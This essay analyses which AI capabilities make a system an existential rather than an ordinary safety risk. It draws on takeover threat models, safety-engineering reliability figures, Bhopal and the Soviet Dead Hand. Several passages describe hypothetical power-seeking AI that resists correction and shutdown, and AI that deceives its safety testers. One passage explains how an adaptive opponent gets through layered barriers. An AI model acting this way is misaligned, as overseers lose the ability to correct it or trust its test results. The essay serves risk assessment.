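# Which capabilities make an AI system an existential risk rather than an ordinary safety risk

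## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems can cause the same kinds of harm as other machinery, as when a warehouse robot strikes a worker or a faulty controller wrecks a pump. More recently, researchers have asked whether some AI systems could help cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. Engineers concerned with the first kind of harm and researchers concerned with the second both use the words "safety", "risk" and "control", but often mean different things by them.

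A heating thermostat and a general AI agent sit near opposite ends of the range. The thermostat measures a room's temperature, switching the boiler on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a general AI agent in its glossary as a system that makes plans to achieve goals and carries out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes. The agent acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents.

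The thermostat and the agent can both fail, and a thermostat that sticks in January can kill a frail person, but only the agent appears in arguments about extinction. The agent can do more damage, but that explains little, because devices not much more sophisticated than a thermostat regulate parts of chemical plants, where a fault can kill a great many people. Calling the agent "more intelligent" doesn't help either, unless we specify which of its abilities makes the difference. So the question is which capabilities turn an AI system from a hazard that people can live with and fix into a threat to humanity as a whole.

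### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential (both quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts these catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, one without civilisation, or one where civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change.

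*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives two kinds of reason for not defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction. First, extinction will happen eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the definition would have to specify *premature* extinction. Second, some outcomes look about as bad even without extinction. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level, with advanced technology never re-emerging, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently.

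Work on AI often replaces Ord's third category with a slightly different one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse, and permanent human disempowerment. They use the last term to mean that humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and has no realistic way of regaining it. People might remain alive, numerous and materially comfortable.

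The change matters because a comfortable disempowerment, unlike Ord's locked-in dystopia, is not bad by definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes "this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" a separate premise, the last of six. Greaves goes further and allows that, from an impartial view, another kind of entity could replace humans without catastrophe if it had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. An assessor does better to count permanent disempowerment as existential anyway, because humans could not take power back if their successors turned out not to deserve it.

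Permanence is also hard to confirm. Greaves points out that someone living just after a worldwide AI-assisted takeover could not be certain that it would last. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has a similar difficulty with AI systems that escape human control, because observers can see the full phenomenon only once nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. People can estimate the risk beforehand, but to do so they have to look at what a system can do and where it operates.

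A little probability notation shows how far a disaster can fall short of an existential one. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation, and E the event that at least one of the three existential outcomes occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of E in two:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Q is the chance, given the catastrophe, that humanity avoids all three outcomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the catastrophe has a probability of 2% and Q is 95%. The first term is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Someone who argues only for the 2% has shown a terrible risk, but not whether humanity would survive or rebuild. The second term, which is easy to forget, covers futures without a catastrophe, such as a slow handover of decisions that ends in permanent disempowerment.

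### Ordinary safety risk

An ordinary safety risk is a risk of harm, possibly severe, that people can contain, repair and learn from. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. Bostrom calls a risk "endurable" if its targets can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates them or cripples them for good. Only a risk that is both global and terminal counts as existential. A conventional world war counts as endurable, and so does a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years.

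The test applies to humanity as a whole, even though a fatal accident is terminal for the person it kills. Humanity deals with accidents by trial and error. Bostrom's examples of disasters that shaped this approach include the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the gas leak at Bhopal in India. After such a disaster, investigators can study the wreckage and regulators can change the rules. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to do that, so the usual approach, which Bostrom describes as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", does not work for it.

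### Takeover, and two senses of "control"

Takeover means that AI systems gain power over humanity that people cannot take back. It is a stronger idea than "loss of control", the term more common in policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the difference between those two cases. In a takeover, regaining control is impossible and the AI systems also have power over humanity. A self-copying program that nobody could ever delete from the internet would be permanently out of control, but it would not have taken over if all it did was slow down some servers.

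Every takeover permanently disempowers humanity and is therefore an existential catastrophe, but not every existential catastrophe is a takeover. For example, people could use an AI system to design a weapon that ends civilisation while the system does exactly what they ask. The definition of takeover also does not specify a speed. Some researchers picture a sudden seizure of power, while others picture an accumulation over many years.

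Engineers use "control" differently. For them, a control system is a device or program, such as a thermostat, that keeps a physical process near a target by measuring and adjusting it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a safety engineering method in which control is lost when a process leaves its safe bounds. By that standard, a thermostat stuck in the "on" position has lost control of the room, but the householder still has control of the thermostat and can turn it off at the wall. Arguments about existential risk concern this second kind of control, which people have over the machine.

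Barrett and colleagues also explain why traditional hazard analysis suits thermostats better than AI. It was developed for systems that behave mostly deterministically, do not learn, and have explicitly programmed objectives. AI models may break all of those assumptions, and when one is the controller, the overall system can become dangerous even though every component works as intended.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

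People who call an AI system narrow may mean that it has a narrow goal or that it has a narrow range of abilities. These meanings are unrelated, and only the second bears on which capabilities make a system dangerous.

The standard example of a narrow goal is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. The imaginary system's only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, but its abilities are broad. According to the wiki, even with roughly human-level intelligence it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them, and it would also work on improving its own intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a similar example, in which people tell a superintelligence to solve one mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

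Both stories rely on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an assessor cannot infer a system's abilities from how small its goal is. The thermostat has both a narrow goal and narrow abilities, so it is easy to be reassured by its goal when the reassurance should come from its abilities. An agent with a bank account and unrestricted internet access could also have the sole goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, and it would be much less reassuring.

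Narrow AI means a system competent in one task or domain. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. It contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which performs a wide range of tasks across various domains.

Carlsmith warns in a footnote that contrasting "narrow" with "general" systems tends to blur the difference between how well a system can *learn* new tasks and how well it can *perform* them. A system can be good at one and bad at the other. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, used one learning method to master chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games, but a copy trained on chess can play only chess. By contrast, a large language model frozen after training can translate, write software and summarise contracts, but it learns nothing lasting from these tasks.

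Definitions in use mix performance and learning. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes narrow AI in a single table entry as trained for a specific task or family of tasks (performance) and as lacking "transfer learning ability" (learning). *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses learning alone. It defines a system as narrow if people have to re-prompt or retrain it whenever circumstances change in a way that matters. By that definition, most of today's foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, are narrow.

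That seems backwards as a guide to danger, though it may be a useful way to measure how much work a system makes for its operators. A model that can already break into computers, write persuasive letters and design experiments has those abilities whether it taught itself or engineers spent a year tuning it. So a judgment of danger should depend on performance. The ability to learn is a reason to expect that today's judgment may not hold next year.

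### Four candidates, and what it would take for one to be necessary

Four capabilities are the main candidates for what makes an AI system an existential risk rather than an ordinary safety risk. Episodic memory is a stored record of particular past events that a system can retrieve and use. Manipulation is changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Long-horizon planning is choosing and carrying out actions because a model of the world predicts they will serve an objective in the distant future. General competence is the ability to perform well across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones.

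Other authors divide the capabilities differently. Carlsmith uses advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (roughly, understanding how power would help one's plans). The 2026 edition of the safety report lists seven in a table it describes as non-exhaustive. The table includes planning, and it covers manipulation under deception and persuasion. Memory has no separate row. General competence doesn't either, presumably because the report deals only with general-purpose systems and so assumes it.

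A claim about any of these capabilities may be that it is *necessary* for an AI system to pose an existential risk, or that it is *sufficient*. A charged battery is necessary for a mobile phone to make a call, but it is not sufficient, because the phone also needs a signal. Dropping the phone into the sea is sufficient to stop the call but not necessary, because there are many other ways to stop it.

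No capability is enough for takeover on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would all have to be present for a loss of control: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. An excellent planner would still lack one of these factors if it never acted against people's intentions, or if it ran on an isolated computer that nobody consulted.

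The disputes are therefore about whether a capability is necessary, and one plausible route to takeover without it is enough to refute a claim that it is. Such a claim also has to specify the outcome the capability is necessary for. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system with little autonomy could still assist a harmful user, and that a narrow capability can have serious consequences when it works through a powerful interface. Planning might thus be necessary for an AI system to take over but not for it to contribute to extinction, because a human could supply the plan. A capability that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still matter a good deal by making a bad outcome more likely.

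Researchers have not settled which combination of capabilities is enough to make an AI system an existential risk. Carlsmith had not heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. According to the 2026 safety report, experts disagree about which combination of capabilities is needed and at what level. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, from November 2026, still treats the combination of warning signs as unresolved.

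### Where AI stands in late 2026

General models now work as agents like the one at the start of this comparison, carrying out long computer tasks with tools. Most of the systems that run boilers, pumps and production lines are still narrow, and many contain no AI at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, reports early signs that highly autonomous, general-purpose, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". It singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for its skill at attacking computer systems, as the kind of model that needs continuous study. It also says that current capabilities are not enough for a loss of control, but it bases this on the international safety report, whose evidence stops in December 2025. That evidence is now a year old, which is a long time in this field.

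An assessor with a particular system to judge can take the questions in this order:

1. Would the harm stay passive, or would it resist correction?
2. What can the system affect, and who can use it?
3. Does it plan, and how far ahead?
4. What can it remember?
5. How well can it manipulate people?
6. How general is its competence?
7. What could several narrow systems do together?
8. What do the answers add up to?

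## Step 1: Ask whether the harm would stay passive or resist correction

A plane crash or nuclear meltdown may do enormous damage, but the damage doesn't work against the people responding to it. Carlsmith calls this kind of damage passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, is very hard to clean up, but wind and water carry it regardless of what the clean-up crews plan, so a crew that finds a method that works can keep using it.

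Carlsmith contrasts this with a capable AI agent whose objectives conflict with people's. Such an agent could have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. If people lost control of it, it would try to defeat their attempts to stop it, perhaps more skilfully than they could respond. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to take that power away. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

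This argument is conditional and doesn't show that any particular system would behave this way. But it suggests first asking whether the source of a possible harm would change its behaviour in a way that defeated people's attempts to stop the harm.

### Things that spread without planning

Some hazards fall between passive harms and power-seeking agents. In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical tiny machines that copy themselves without limit). These are closer to a power-seeking agent than nuclear fallout is, because they replicate effectively, but they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

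Harm can grow much larger when its source copies itself. A leak of forty tonnes of gas cannot grow, but if each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round. Carlsmith thinks a serious AI failure is better compared to an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory than to a plane crash, because the virus gets harder to contain as it spreads.

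Still, people can beat a pathogen with measures it cannot anticipate, as they did when vaccination eradicated smallpox. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that vaccines, masks and hand-washing together substantially reduce the risk of infection, although none is fully effective.

Evolution complicates this, because bacteria that survive an antibiotic leave descendants that also survive it. Carlsmith retells an example from software. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms replicated, so he tested each new mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them avoided deletion.

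None of those organisms had a plan, so resistance to correction doesn't require one. But selection produces a way past a barrier only after many copies have failed to get past it, and people can watch those failures and respond. A planning agent could work out a route in advance and make no visible attempt until it expected to succeed. A computer virus is an intermediate case, because the program itself may be quite fixed while its human author reads about the latest defences and releases a new version.

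An assessor should record whether the source of harm could adapt and, if so, whether by selection among copies, through a human who controls it, or by its own planning.

### Why the death toll does not mark the difference

Sorting hazards by how many people they could kill can't replace this step, as the disaster at Bhopal shows. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at a pesticide plant in the Indian city and set off a violent reaction. About 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped over the neighbouring slums. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800 and cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days, with another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The French government's accident database, ARIA, gives a range of 3,000 to 25,000 deaths.

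By these counts, Bhopal may well have been deadlier than the Chernobyl reactor explosion, for which *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* quotes an International Atomic Energy Agency estimate of 4,056 deaths. Yet the gas dispersed, and later that month, according to ARIA, the plant briefly restarted pesticide production just to get rid of the remaining methyl isocyanate.

The rest of the clean-up went badly. Broughton describes toxic chemicals and heavy metals leaking from the site into the groundwater twenty years later. Prokerala's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice on 42nd anniversary* (2026) reports that 337 tonnes of hazardous waste left the factory only in January 2025, for incineration elsewhere, and that survivors are still demanding medical care. Many of the people involved never recovered. But human neglect delayed the repair, and humanity as a whole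 was never in danger, so Bhopal was an extreme case of an ordinary hazard.

Even a far higher death toll would not necessarily make a risk existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of a catastrophic risk, which is more than a hundred times the highest of these estimates for Bhopal. Existential risks are a subset of catastrophic risks.

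Passive harm can be existential too. A large enough asteroid could end humanity, even though it would do nothing to resist a spacecraft sent to deflect it. The number of deaths is also an unreliable guide to whether a harm is existential, because humanity could be disempowered while everyone lived comfortably.

A harm can become existential in two ways. It can be physically so large, or spread so far, that nobody is left to recover from it, or its source can resist correction until people have lost the power to correct it. Resistance alone isn't enough. If a weak agent tries to avoid being switched off and fails, that is an ordinary safety problem, even though its cause is alarming.

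The two possibilities need different checks. For physical scale, the assessor works out how much could be released, how quickly, and whom it could reach. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, explains why a total is not enough. The collider's magnets store on the order of ten billion joules, but the machine is divided into separate sectors, so the energy is not all in one place as it would be in a bomb. The rate of release, the volume the energy goes into, and the fraction that reaches whatever it might damage also matter. For a self-copying hazard, the assessor needs the growth rate as well as the starting amount.

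An inventory of this kind is much less reassuring when a system might resist correction, because it lists only what the system can affect today, and a system that seeks power might gain the ability to affect more. The assessor has to find out whether the system could notice an attempt at correction, work out a response and carry it out.

### How engineers assess a passive hazard

Engineers have mature methods for assessing devices that guard against physical hazards. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment, such as a device that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand distinguishes two requirements on such a device: what it must do, and how likely it must be to do it. Engineers call this likelihood its safety integrity.

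The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, gives these figures:

| Level | Fails when needed | Cuts the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times | 10 to 100 |
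| SIL 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 times | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Equipment that works continuously has a separate scale in failures per hour, as Engineers Ireland, a professional body, explains.

The figures come from failure rates. In the 61508 Association's example, a shut-off valve develops a hidden dangerous fault about 2.1 times in every million hours of operation. Staff test it once a year, so a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. Multiplying 0.0000021 by 4,380 gives roughly 0.009, so the valve will fail slightly less than 1% of the times someone needs it.

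The example has two of these valves in line, and either can stop the flow. If they failed independently, both would fail about once in 8,000 demands, based on the association's failure data. But a bad batch of parts or a careless technician can disable both. The association assumes that one in ten of each valve's faults has a shared cause like this, which raises the pair's failure rate to about once in 950 demands. Shared causes then account for roughly nine-tenths of the pair's failures.

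Tests can also miss faults. The association calculates that the complete system, including its sensors and electronics, cuts the risk by a factor of 717 if every test finds every fault. If the tests miss some faults, including 15% of those in the valves, the factor drops to 295.

### Three barriers, with and without an opponent

Suppose a tank of toxic liquid has three barriers, any one of which would prevent a disaster, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With shared causes, a simple version of the calculation is:

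P(all three fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Here p is the probability that each barrier fails, and β is the share of those failures that come from a cause disabling all three. If β is 10%, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than a millionth, so the probability that all three barriers fail is about one in a thousand. If β is 100%, the second and third barriers add no protection.

An opponent can also raise p itself. The last three rows of this table use invented values for how far:

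| Situation | Each barrier fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One failure in ten has a shared cause | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures coincide fully | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Independent, with an opponent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Independent, with a better opponent | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Coinciding, with the better opponent | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

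The engineer's "once in 100" rate is an average over emergencies that occur regardless of the equipment's condition. An opponent can raise that rate by waiting for the maintenance day or by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent one-in-100 chance of success and nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An opponent that can attack the three barriers one after another, keeping its progress and making up to a hundred attempts at each, gets through all of them about a quarter of the time. If it has to beat all three in a single attempt and start again after each failure, a hundred attempts give it only about one chance in 10,000. Detecting attempts and resetting the barriers therefore matter at least as much as the number of barriers.

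With AI, the measured rate may also be wrong. Carlsmith points out that a system with bad objectives may have an incentive to pass its safety tests and deceive the people who run them. Aeroplanes and nuclear plants have no such incentive. The closest comparison Carlsmith finds among familiar technologies is computer security, where defenders must anticipate an adversary's moves. Carlsmith leaves open whether real systems will behave like this, but if they could, a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety.

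Safeguards for AI can share weaknesses even without deception. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give an example like the one above, in which ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't give a value for β.

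Some experimental evidence comes from software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running on 23 AI models wrote 48 versions of the same program in three languages. Different versions had substantial failures in common. The paper also reports that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A company that asks one AI model to check another's work may therefore have fewer independent barriers than it thinks.

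### From a first failure to an existential outcome

Getting past the barriers around one system is still a long way from ending humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps in between, for cases that run through an acute catastrophe:

1. An AI system, or somebody using one, starts a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. People try to intervene and fail.
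5. A catastrophe follows on the scale of civilisation.
6. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail.
7. The outcome is existential.

They treat this sequence as an illustration, since a given case may combine or skip steps. Gradual disempowerment has a different sequence, in which people lose the ability to make the decisions they have handed over. In either case, each transition needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI system could shut down a power grid supports the second step and perhaps part of the third.

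The Bhopal disaster followed the first four steps on a local scale, with industrial equipment in place of the AI. Water entered the tank, gas escaped and spread over a sleeping city, and the plant's defences failed. Broughton describes how the injured soon overwhelmed hospitals, where doctors didn't know exactly which gas they were dealing with. But the size of the tank and the weather limited the spread, and the rest of India and the world could send help.

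Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that the later steps are independent of the earlier ones. A communications failure delays the repair crews, and the delay makes the failure worse. Several emergency arrangements may all depend on the same network or institution, so counting them gives a false impression of safety.

A passive hazard reaches the later steps only if its physical effects happen to lead there, whereas an agent that resists correction could work toward each step deliberately. For example, it could copy itself before anyone intervened, or disrupt the communications people need to recover. An assessor who assigns a low probability to each step because it would take bad luck needs to ask whether the system could bring it about on purpose.

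### Ordinary accidents also defeat several barriers at once

A safety engineer may find the contrast between accidents and opponents exaggerated. Bhopal had a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but all three were out of action on the night of the accident. According to ARIA, the refrigeration had been off since June and the scrubber since 23 October, whereas Broughton says the scrubber was shut down three weeks before the accident. The flare had been out of action for three months according to Broughton, and for a few days according to ARIA. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by the British safety regulator, adds that operators tried to start the scrubber during the emergency and couldn't. A water curtain came on an hour late and was too weak.

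The barriers failed together without an opponent searching for that combination. The plant was losing money, its managers were preparing it for sale, and ARIA attributes many of the defects to cost-cutting. If each of the three barriers had a nominal failure rate of one in 100, multiplying those rates would have put the chance of all three failing at one in a million, but that night it was certain. According to Chin's summary, the sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, because small failures can interact in unforeseen ways and cause disaster even when each component seems to be working as intended.

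The objection is right that an assessor should never take independence for granted, whether or not there is an opponent. But the two kinds of hazard still differ, most clearly after people respond. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers revised the analysis and changed the protection. Their original estimate had been badly wrong, but the helium did not adapt to the new valves. An intelligent opponent can look for another route when people close one, and it may also learn from the attempt to stop it.

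The cause that disabled all three barriers at Bhopal was confined to one plant and its management. It did not disable the world's other chemical plants, governments or hospitals. For an ordinary accident to become existential, a shared cause would have to disable defences that widely, or the hazard would have to be too large for those defences to matter. Perrow's argument gives a reason to worry about a shared cause where many essential services depend on the same AI models. An assessor should look for one even if nothing in the system could plan or resist.

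A human opponent can also cause a harm that stays passive. Union Carbide, the plant's owner, long maintained that a saboteur caused the Bhopal disaster, though Broughton says numerous independent sources disputed this. If it had been true, the plant would have faced an intelligent opponent before the leak, but the gas would still have been passive afterwards. Similarly, a person who resists correction can attack others using an AI system that never resists anyone, so a finding that the system's own harm would stay passive covers only accidents and the system's own behaviour.

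## Step 2: Establish what the system can affect and who can use it

A float switch is a simple control system that opens or closes a valve when water reaches a set height. In a toilet cistern, a faulty switch wets the bathroom floor. The same kind of switch could trigger the floodgates of a dam, where a fault could drown people in the valley below. An engineer couldn't tell which outcome to expect by studying the switch alone, because that depends on what the switch controls.

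Access means the machinery, networks, money, data and people that a system's outputs can reach. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it. They ask which interfaces and permissions let it turn its abilities into action, over what period, and under whose supervision.

An assessor should answer those questions before testing how clever the system is. Access is usually easier to establish, since a record of the system's connections doesn't depend on how it behaves in a test. Access also limits the damage a plain malfunction can do. It doesn't limit what a power-seeking system might do, so even a system with few connections has to go through the later steps.

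### Listing the connections

The last column of this table describes an invented program that controls the gates of a dam.

| Connection | What to write down | The dam program |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Every motor, valve, heater or weapon the outputs can move, and how far | Six floodgates, each of which can open fully |
| Networks | The machines it can send data to, and what those machines control | The control room, and a second dam downstream |
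| Money | The accounts it can spend from, and the limits on them | None |
| Permissions | What it can do without approval, and whether it can change its own settings | It can open the gates halfway; beyond that, an engineer has to confirm |
| People | Who acts on its outputs, how quickly, and with what other information | Operators who release water according to its flood forecast |

For each entry, the assessor next assumes the most harmful output that the hardware allows, even if the system has never produced it, and follows the physical consequences until they run out or something independent of the system stops them. Suppose the reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres of water and the open gates release 2,000 cubic metres a second. The reservoir would empty in about 14 hours. The flood could wreck every town along the river, but it couldn't reach the next valley.

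The engineer's confirmation may not be a reliable safeguard. If the same program that controls the gates also requests the confirmation, the fault that opens the gates might also skip the request. A steel stop that keeps the gates at least half shut would work even if the program failed.

The easiest connection to overlook is the people who act on a system's output. A forecasting program that can't move a dam's floodgates itself can still affect them if the operators always do what it recommends. An assessor can check how often the operators have overruled it, and whether they have any other way of knowing how much rain is coming.

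The list of users includes the intended operators, maintenance staff, anyone who could steal a password, and anyone who could feed the system false data. If a developer has published a model for download, anyone could use it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### The Dead Hand and the false alarm

The most dangerous thing that anyone has connected to a simple control system may be the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Nikita Khrushchev remarked in 1959 that "our rockets will fire automatically". In 1984 the Soviet military first tested Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it worked, drawing on the journalist Nicholas Thompson's account of Valery Yarynich, who helped build it:

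1. In a crisis, officials switched the system on.
2. It monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors indicated an attack, it tried to contact political and military leaders.
4. If it couldn't reach them, it treated retaliation as due.

ABC News adds that the system was not totally automatic. In the usual account, an officer in a deep underground command post still had to authorise the launch. *The Dead Hand* (2009) casts some doubt on this, citing declassified interviews with former Soviet officials that suggest the system may have needed no human approval. But the same interviews contain doubts about the system's reliability, and some people questioned whether the military ever fully deployed it. Decades later, outsiders still can't say with confidence whether human approval, the most important safeguard, was required.

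Yarynich defended the design as a way of preventing a hasty launch. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway can wait to find out whether a warning is real. This argument is serious because the Soviet Union had already received a false warning.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed an American missile launch, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to report to his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

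Petrov had no authority to launch anything, contrary to popular versions of the story, and officers above him might also have doubted the alarm. Perimeter was not yet in service, and it probably wouldn't have reacted anyway, because it required actual explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A controller that launched on the satellite signal alone would have started a nuclear war that night. An assessor therefore needs to know what can trigger a system as well as what it can affect.

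Such a controller needs none of the four candidate capabilities. It acts on present readings, so it doesn't need episodic memory. It follows a fixed rule with no model of the consequences, so it doesn't plan. It doesn't manipulate anyone, and it is competent at only one thing. People did the planning beforehand, when they wrote the rule and built the missiles. The controller also wouldn't adapt if someone tried to stop it, although Perimeter was designed to work when the people best placed to stop it were dead.

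Nuclear war might still fall short of an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists it as a potential catastrophic risk, defined as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. People live in many places, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. But if a nuclear war could leave humanity permanently at subsistence level, which is hard to rule out, a very simple controller could cause an existential catastrophe. The controller couldn't carry out a takeover, because no AI system would end up with power over anyone.

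### How much the officer is worth

A person can reduce the chance that such a system launches by mistake. As a rough example with hypothetical figures, suppose that convincing false alarms occur at random, on average once every 20 years, and that an automatic system launches on every one. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. An officer who catches 95% of the false alarms cuts the average number that get through from 2.5 to 0.125, and the chance of a mistaken launch to about 12%.

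But if the officer has come to trust the machine because it has long been reliable, they may catch only half. The chance is then 71%, even though a human still makes every decision.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from Singapore's RSIS, warns that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on an AI model's recommendations because these can seem more objective than human judgment. It also notes that there is little data from real nuclear crises for training or testing a model, so good results in simulations may not carry over. An attacker could exploit operators' reliance on the model. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts, including former military officials, warn that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty decision to launch.

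### What governments have promised

In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a broader policy of keeping humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Both positions appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems.

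The word "informing" matters because the failure in 1983 was in the information, and the US–China wording would allow a machine to assemble the whole picture on which a president decides. This part of the work is already changing. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyse and interpret vast streams of data.

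In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, in a resolution that is not legally binding. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS reports that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The American, British and French governments objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for these systems, and Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first.

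There has been little progress in 2026. In May, the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met to review it. One draft named AI among the nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. InDepthNews reports that the negotiators later dropped the language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. They still couldn't agree on a final text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

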